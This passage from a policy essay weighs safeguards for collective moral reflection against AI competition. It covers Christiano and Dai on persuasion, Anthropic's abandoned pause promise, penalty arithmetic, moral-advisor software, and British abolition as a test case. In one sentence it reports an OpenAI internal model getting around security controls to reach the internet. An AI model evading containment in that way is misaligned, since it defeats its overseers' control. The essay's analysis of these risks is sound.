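Christiano doesn't expect decoupling ever to be complete, mainly because of persuasion. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, but each conversation is also a chance to mislead. Each has a reason to become smarter quickly, either to manipulate the other or to resist manipulation, and this may push them to rely on AI systems they don't trust. They could deliberate separately, but might then be unable to trust each other when they met again. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Wei Dai replied that almost nobody was studying how to define manipulation or enforce such agreements.

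Bargaining is another difficulty. Before Alice and Bob know who will end up more powerful, both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. But they talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, so one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything. The winner then has much less reason to make the promise. Christiano suggests a hasty, minimal agreement, such as eventually dividing resources the way they would have if they had never learned who won. He admits that such fixes are strange, though he worries less about bargaining than about persuasion. The risk of bargaining too late is another reason to agree on limits early, as Britain did with its 14-day rule for embryos.

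Decoupling deliberation from competition would remove a check on some bad thinking. Christiano imagines people who never bother to decide what to do with their resources, a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to absurd conclusions, and someone careless enough to eventually build a dangerous AI. Such people now tend to lose influence to others who think more carefully. If they were protected from competition, they would keep their resources however badly they reasoned.

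He also expects any form of decoupling to help some people at others' expense. Limits on advertising, for example, hurt the people who can afford the most of it, and those people may use their influence to block the limits while they still can.

### Would protected communities go backwards?

Dai thought the loss of discipline might be much worse than Christiano allowed. Perhaps competition is the only reason people deliberate as well as they do. Dai pointed out that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without such pressure, societies might slide back or drift at random, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

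Christiano replied that the disagreement was about how many people would go wrong. If only a few did, competition would usefully limit their influence. If nearly everyone did, groups would have to keep splitting so that the worst could fail. He saw little evidence that societies would get stuck permanently. He noted that violence and insecure property seem to play an essential role in many cases of decline, whereas the world he had in mind would be safe and comfortable for everybody.

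Dai conceded that nobody could offer direct evidence of permanent decline, but saw severe decline already under way on both sides of American politics. In local policy debates, people judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex. Friends whom Dai had considered sensible were certain that the 2020 election had been stolen, and no argument could change their minds. Dai suggested two causes. People hold some beliefs partly to signal what kind of person they are, so beliefs may change as aimlessly as fashions in clothes. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits of argument, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done.

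Dai and Christiano gave very different estimates of the damage. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second, so on his figures, about 5% more of the total value would be lost without competition. Even so, he rated bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

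Neither estimate rests on data, and a few bad years in one country are weak evidence about centuries. The key question is whether people who fall for bad ideas eventually recover. Christiano's main fear was that they would use AI to make a mistaken view permanent before recovering, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Such restrictions also make sense on Dai's view, because a society whose thinking is getting worse has even less reason to make its present views permanent.

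Communities can also keep some of the discipline that competition provides without its worst dangers. Christiano would much rather see states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. If people are free to leave, the penalty for a community that reasons badly is losing members rather than being defeated in war.

A comment in the same discussion pointed out that people often argue partly to win status, allies or jobs, so it is still unclear how they would argue, or whether they would bother, once AI systems competed for them. There may also be little time to deliberate. Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more while AI competed on their behalf, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

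### A promise to pause

Until people have AI systems that can compete for them, safeguards will depend on promises and rules. Anthropic's promise to pause is a good test of a safeguard that one competitor adopted alone. The promise concerned catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but a delay costs a company about the same whatever the reason.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched dangerous abilities in the company's models to required protections. The company originally committed to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than it could put those protections in place, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

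Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which weakened the company's case for asking others to act. Second, politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, some of the protections that future models would need were beyond what any single company could provide.

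Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a "collective action problem": if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

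Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals' models and protections. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them and delay if necessary. A company gives up little by making conditional promises like these, and they could reassure a rival that wants to slow down. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

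The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a convincing warning to others. But they had always doubted that the company would pause. A footnote in the old policy had let it lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections.

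They conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody would keep. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. The change still matters, because Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

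Companies have nevertheless delayed training on their own since then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it was moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

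A company can wait only about as long as its lead over competitors lasts. CA23 (2026), in the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use when it matters most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

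Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he wants to slow down. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because they compete for the same staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that this strategy also pulls others into a faster race. Delays of a few weeks may help engineers fix security problems, but they are far too short for a society to rethink its values.

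### Laws and voters

A law can bind every company in a country, so that none loses to a domestic rival by complying. California, New York and the European Union already require leading AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A Senate draft from that month would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would protect collective reflection only if courts counted a change in people's values as harm.

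The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. A single national standard is easier for companies to follow, but it would stop states from trying different safeguards and learning from each other. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would let most of those experiments continue.

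American support for slower AI development crosses party lines. In a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

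But President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears China would gain. Voters who disagree have no obvious party to turn to, since 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. A poll about the speed of AI development also doesn't show how much income or security people would give up for a delay.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the law requires two chatbot companies to let users take their profiles to a competitor. Either could secretly make the transfer fail and keep customers who would have left. If only one company cheats, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both cheat, each loses 4, because customers become annoyed with chatbots in general.

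Without a penalty, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the United States and China. If B is honest, A gets 10 by cheating and 0 by being honest. If B cheats, A loses 4 by cheating and 10 by being honest. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and each loses 4.

Now suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating and impose a penalty, *F*. If B is honest, A's expected result from cheating is:

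10 − 0.5 × *F*

The average profit from cheating is negative only if the penalty, *F*, is more than 20. A penalty of 15 is larger than the gain but still leaves an average profit of 2.5. If A expects B to cheat, cheating improves A's position by only 6, so a penalty above 12 is enough. A penalty above 20 therefore deters A whether or not A expects B to cheat.

In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

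| What is different | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Better inspection | 10 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Much worse inspection | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Smaller gain | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| Smaller gain and better inspection | 4 | 80% | 5 |
| Anyone caught must also hand back the gain | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Inspectors also wrongly punish one honest company in ten | 10 | 50% | 25 |

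In the last row, honesty no longer guarantees safety, so the penalty for cheating has to be higher to make honesty worthwhile.

Large penalties have limits, since a company can't pay more than it is worth. A company that expects cheating to give it lasting dominance may also believe that nobody will be able to punish it afterwards. In these cases, improving inspection and reducing the gains from cheating are more useful than raising fines. No court can reliably fine a country, so the penalty has to be something its rivals are able and willing to do, such as withholding computer chips or abandoning the same safeguard.

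### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Cost to whoever adopts it | Can one actor adopt it alone? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent communities | Some income and slower access to good ideas | Yes, under a state that protects them | Partly |
| Delaying irreversible decisions | Anything from almost nothing to losing a race | Only where nobody gains much by acting first | Easily for laws, with difficulty for AI training |
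| Limits on any one AI provider | Lost sales, mostly for the largest company | A country can, within its own market | Mostly |
| Unassisted deliberation | Time, and some errors of fact | Yes | Hardly, but cheating usually gains little |

The Amish have given up many useful technologies and continued to grow, so a community can survive without some competitive advantages. But they don't have to defend themselves, because they live under a government with a powerful army. Independent communities therefore depend on the state around them staying competitive. Inspectors can compare the communities' AI models, as described earlier, but can't see which chatbot people consult at home.

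The disadvantage of delaying depends mainly on whether rivals gain by acting first. A country that refuses votes to AI systems loses almost nothing if its neighbour grants them, and several of the moratoria described earlier held partly because few people were in a hurry to break them. But whoever is first to claim space resources or train powerful AI may gain a lasting advantage.

A delay in AI development is also difficult to verify, because a company can train a model without telling anyone. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their AI. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool,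 but points out that it isn't affected by later training, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss while making its models more capable in other ways. Outside evaluators working inside the company would see much more, and Anthropic has begun to let some in.

A company that limited its own market share would mostly send customers to less scrupulous rivals, so limits on providers have to come from governments. A country can impose them on any company that wants to do business there, as Germany does with television companies. Countries without a leading AI company have the least to lose from such limits, but they can expect more resistance from the governments of countries that have one. Compliance is easier to check for the volunteer panels described earlier than for the other safeguards.

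Of the safeguards, unassisted deliberation creates the smallest competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage would grow if a parliament had to respond to a crisis while other governments used AI to decide faster, but the parliament could still keep AI out of slower decisions about values. The safeguard is also easier to introduce before people become dependent on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, only 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide how to vote.

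A designer can therefore start with unassisted deliberation and independent communities, which need nobody else's agreement. The designer can also press national governments to limit providers. International negotiation is slow and difficult, so it makes sense to save it for the few delays that fail if one rival refuses to take part.

### If people set the pace

All of this assumes that whoever drops a safeguard gains a lot. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to think the gain may often be smaller. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of that change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.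 In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait for clinical trials unless somebody finds a faster way to run them.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI companies for ignoring such obstacles, and some of the companies' critics for relying mainly on slower AI development to keep society safe. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society better at withstanding harm. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, which they think has happened in the resistance to self-driving cars.

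If they are right, safeguards are easier to keep than it seems. A country that delays a new use of AI for a year may lose little to its rivals, whose hospitals and courts also take years to change. In the example of the two companies, reducing the gain from 10 to 4 cut the necessary penalty from 20 to 8. A country could also reform its own institutions without waiting for others.

The gain would grow if AI took over improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and want to measure progress towards it with long, open-ended research tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

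The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly applies less well to chatbots. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI changes how it treats patients, but someone who wants moral advice only has to open an app. ChatGPT reached its current audience within about four years. Limits on providers are therefore more urgent than the slow pace of institutions would suggest.

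## Checking that safeguards do not block moral progress

Safeguards that survive competition can still do harm if they stop a society from correcting its moral mistakes. Past societies tolerated things that later generations found appalling, and ours probably does too. If AI can find moral errors that people miss, barriers to its influence can prolong those errors and the suffering they cause.

European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, and 10% to 15% of them died on the voyage. Suppose an AI could have persuaded Parliament in 1750 that the trade was wrong. A law that kept the AI out of the debate to protect collective reflection would have been a disaster, because British ships carried well over a million more people before Britain banned the trade in 1807.

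The same may be true now. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, says that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Chickens seem to feel pain and fear. If an AI could convince people to stop killing them, a safeguard that delayed the change by a year would allow about 73 billion more deaths. Like the captives on the ships, the chickens would have no say in how long the delay lasted.

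### Software that gives moral advice

The hope that AI could improve people's moral decisions predates today's chatbots. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of a judge who knows all the facts, takes no sides and is always consistent. Real people lack information, let their feelings distort their judgement, and often fail to do what they think is right. In the 1990s, for example, governments responded to outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India with military quarantines, but did nothing similar about HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which did more harm.

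Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a software adviser that would take a person's own values, gather the facts and rank the options. For example, it would tell someone who cares about animals which nearby restaurants avoid factory-farmed meat. People who couldn't put their values into words could answer questions, and the adviser would work out their rules from the answers.

Sometimes the advice would be unwelcome. A user who wants to do as much good as possible might learn that this means giving away half their income. They might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that their theory demands too much. Either way, they would have compared their principles with their instincts.

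Later work has made the idea more practical. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue that AI could reduce moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias, and use allocating donated kidneys as a test case. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser that combines several language models.

John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was captain of a slave ship in the early 1750s. He found the trade "disagreeable" but had no moral scruples about it, according to Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*. An AI adviser that took his values as given might have helped him run the ship, but it would have done little to help him see that the trade was wrong. He published an attack on the trade only in 1788. By then, according to University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, abolitionists had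 begun to challenge it seriously.

Giubilini and Savulescu anticipate this problem and propose "moral filters". Experts would build basic limits into the software, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal, but they would base these limits on principles that society already enforces. In Jamaica in 1750, colonial law treated enslaved people as property, so a filter against theft could have stopped the software from helping anyone escape. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such filters would give wrong answers in some very rare cases, but most people in Jamaica were enslaved, so this case would not have been rare.

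Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object that advisers of this kind work only for people whose values are already right. They also worry that users will lose their moral skills, much as drivers who rely on a navigation app never learn the roads. Someone who is told that an act is wrong, but not shown why, may not recognise similar cases.

Landes and colleagues therefore prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which supplies facts, points out contradictions and asks what the user means. In the 2026 self-reflection experiment described earlier, a chatbot that asked questions improved group discussions. Such an adviser might have asked Newton what he found disagreeable about his work, but he was a captain who made his living from the slave trade and could have stopped answering.

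In another essay for Forethought, MacAskill makes a broader case for what he calls deliberative AI, meaning tools that check facts, make forecasts, coach people through big decisions and advise politicians. He thinks society could fail by relying on AI advice too much or too little, and guesses that too little is more likely. Officials may distrust AI, face rules against buying it, or have no time to learn how to use it before the most important decisions.

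This is only a guess, and it fits governments better than private life, where people already consult chatbots freely. But it is a good reason to avoid broad bans. It is a much weaker reason to allow AI in an assembly's discussion and vote, because members can still use it to prepare.

### Would more reflection lead to the right answer?

The objection assumes that most changes AI encouraged would be improvements. One argument for this is that anyone who thinks long and clearly enough will arrive at the right values, so AI that speeds up thinking will speed up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly reject this idea.

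MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people with very different beliefs all want health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for nearly any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to do with them, and may find they disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres they will still be close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

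Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the American government was pressing it to do so and its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past progress is a poor guide too. People naturally judge history by present values, so it will look like progress to them whatever happened. And much of the real progress happened because the victims protested. Chickens can't protest, and a company could design digital minds that never complained.

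MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma. If moral questions have correct answers, those answers may seem alien to most people, and people may choose not to learn them or not to act on them. If there are no correct answers, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing, even after AI has corrected all their factual mistakes. For example, two people who decided that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest.

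One good reply is that many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and AI could settle many of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but think enough disagreement would remain to matter. Another good reply is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so in a much richer world they would spend more on doing good. But so far, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would produce at a 5% return.

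However, MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard. They ask whether humanity would reach something close to the best possible future, and small disagreements could prevent that. Ending the slave trade didn't require its opponents to agree on the best possible future. An AI that only corrected factual errors and obvious inconsistencies could still bring about many improvements of that size, so doubts about convergence don't defeat the objection.

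MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make bargains that both sides think improve the world. Bob, who hates litter, might start recycling if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops dropping litter. Such trade could lead to a very good future even if only a few people held the right moral view, perhaps one in a million. But those people must exist and have something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse say concentrated power, threats, and majority votes that ban what minorities value are obstacles to such trade. If they are right, moral progress needs independent communities and limits on powerful companies.

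### Sorting good changes from bad ones

Suppose AI promotes 100 changes in a society's values, 30 good and 70 bad. It is so persuasive that people adopt 90% of each kind when there are no safeguards. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two possible safeguards.

| Safeguard | Good changes adopted | Bad changes adopted | Share of adopted changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
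| None | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| Passes 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Passes half of everything | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The last safeguard, mere delay, prevents 28 bad changes and 12 good ones, and the proportion of good changes among those adopted is no higher than before. It looks useful here only because most of the proposals were bad. If 70 of the 100 had been good, people would have adopted 63 good changes and 27 bad ones without safeguards, and 35 good and 15 bad with mere delay. Delay would have reduced the surplus of good changes over bad ones from 36 to 20, while the safeguard in the middle row would have raised it to 50 by letting through 56 good changes and 6 bad ones.

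Even that safeguard blocks three good changes in the table that people would otherwise have adopted, and one of them might matter as much as the abolition of slavery. If AI were right often enough, no safeguard would be worth this loss. When a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the safeguard in the middle row is worth having unless more than about 88 in 100 proposals are good. If bad changes do three times as much harm, perhaps because nobody can undo them, the threshold rises to about 95. If they do half as much harm because they are easy to repeal, it falls to about 78. Nobody knows how often AI would be right, but strict safeguards make most sense for changes that are hard to reverse.

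No official can reliably tell good changes from bad ones, but even a fairly inaccurate procedure can do some of the sorting if good changes pass it more often than bad ones do. Suppose 90% of good changes and 45% of bad ones pass a test. Two such tests in a row would let through 81% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, about the same as the safeguard in the middle row. One test might be a trial in a few towns, and the other a period for opponents to answer the argument in public. This calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If the towns and the opponents all rely on the same AI, a bad change that passes one test will probably pass the other.

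### The abolition of slavery in Britain

Nearly everyone now agrees that abolishing slavery was right, so abolition is a good test of whether safeguards would let a good change through. It is a much weaker test of how well they would stop a bad one.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how people came to see slavery as wrong. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that debate among comfortable people was not enough. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than factory workers in the North, and many believed it. The best evidence against this claim was that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

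Anderson thinks powerful people easily mistake their own interests for morality, so those who suffer under a rule need ways to object that the powerful can't ignore, such as petitions, boycotts and refusing to work. Her evidence is mostly American, and a single reform can't establish a general law, but the British campaign against the slave trade fits her account. Up to 400,000 Britons stopped buying sugar and rum from slave plantations, according to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*.

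Independent communities greatly helped the movement against slavery. In 1776 the Quakers of the Philadelphia region told their local meetings to disown members who refused to free their slaves, 57 years before Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act. They could do this because they did not need outsiders to agree, and they showed that a prosperous community could give up slaveholding. Quakers also made up nine of the twelve founders of the London committee formed in 1787 to campaign against the slave trade.

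But independence also protected the planters. Jamaica's planter-controlled assembly resisted London's attempts in the 1820s to improve conditions on the plantations. Unlike Quakers who disagreed with their meeting, enslaved workers could not leave if they disagreed with the assembly.

Delay did the most damage to the campaign against the British slave trade. After the Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, the House of Lords insisted on hearing its own witnesses, and the measure failed. War with France began the next year, people came to associate reform with revolution, and the campaign lost most of its strength for a decade. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Making Sense of Moral Change* traces the start of the movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If moral change depends this much on events, a delay may lose the opportunity altogether.

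Intelligent people also argued for delaying abolition. Condorcet, who published the jury theorem, wanted to free slaves over several decades so that their owners wouldn't go bankrupt. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, and Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Even Britain's 1833 abolition act made most freed people keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, as "apprentices" for up to six years. Protests in Britain and the Caribbean ended the scheme early, in 1838.

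A delay could have helped if it had applied to the slave ships. A rule that made people justify irreversible steps in advance would have kept the ships in port. On a ship carrying 300 people, about 30 to 45 died at sea, and at least as many died within a year of landing.

Limits on AI providers are harder to test because there were no AI providers then. The closest equivalent is the press, and Britain had many printers and no licensing, so a small group could publish what it liked. If everyone had instead consulted one chatbot trained on everything in print by 1780, it would mostly have repeated the view that slavery was normal, and several chatbots trained on the same books would have done little better. The historian Robert Fogel, quoted in the Sentience Institute's study of the antislavery movement, wrote that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years".

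Such limits should apply to the size of a provider, not the popularity of an idea. The abolitionists were a small group that changed public opinion within a few years using posters, a logo, book tours and a national network of local branches. An official with the power to stop coordinated persuasion would have had good grounds to stop them.

Deliberation without AI would have made little difference on its own. Parliament debated the slave trade for almost twenty years, and the enslaved people on the ships took no part. A citizens' assembly in Bristol at the time would have included sailors and sugar refiners, but probably nobody who had worked on a plantation.

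A strict ban on help with testimony could have excluded an important witness, Mary Prince, who had been enslaved in Bermuda and Antigua. She dictated her life story to a writer in London, and it was published in 1831. Slavery's defenders attacked the book partly because other people had written it down and edited it. A designer who bars AI from drafting members' speeches should therefore still allow tools that record a witness's own words.

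### Four rules for designers

Some communities should be free to adopt a change before everyone else does. National law can set a minimum standard and let towns, churches and professions go further, as long as members can leave and outsiders don't bear the burden. These communities would run the experiments in living that Mill wanted. They would also reduce the risk of double stagnation, because institutions would not have to wait for the average citizen. Other communities could check which way people move, as Anderson does with slaves and free workers.

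The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take an irreversible step, even if people already take it every day. In 1792 Parliament could have suspended the slave trade for three years while it debated. Merchants would have lost money, but Parliament could have compensated them. But applied literally, this rule would stop many common practices and close every slaughterhouse. Designers should also require some evidence of serious harm and begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as a pause on building new factory farms.

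Every safeguard also needs a review date and a way for reviewers to find out whether it has been separating good changes from bad ones or only slowing them all. Officials could keep a public register of each proposed change and whether the safeguard let it through. Ten years later, reviewers would ask the communities that tried these changes which ones they still supported.

| | Changes communities still support | Changes communities have dropped |
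|---|---|---|
| Number tried | 20 | 30 |
| Let through by a useful safeguard | 16 | 6 |
| Let through by mere delay | 10 | 15 |

The register depends on the first rule, because reviewers can't score a change that nobody has tried. It also has a weakness, since people may support a bad change because they have got used to it. In the abstract of a lecture at Ohio State University, Anderson asks how anyone can know that a society has learned something about morality without assuming that its present beliefs are right. Her answer is to examine how the change came about. Just as doctors put more trust in drug trials designed to prevent wishful thinking, people can put more trust in a moral change if those it affected were able to object. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson finds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work and ended up with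 more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

Finally, AI arguments should be open to inspection. If a chatbot's case for a new law has persuaded many people in private, the law's supporters should have to publish that case, with sources, and give opponents time to reply. Good arguments should survive this more often than bad ones, particularly bad ones that persuade by making many claims quickly. MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models on their accuracy, their reasoning, their ability to detect their own fabrications, and whether they leave users with a better understanding of an issue. The agency should never rate a model's moral conclusions, because it would then become the official judge of persuasion that the safeguards are meant to avoid.

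Inspection matters most when the victims can't speak for themselves. Anderson's methods don't work for chickens or for digital minds trained not to complain, and AI may be one of their few advocates. An assembly on farming could ask an AI to write the strongest case for the animals, publish it a month in advance, and let farmers and vets respond before the vote.
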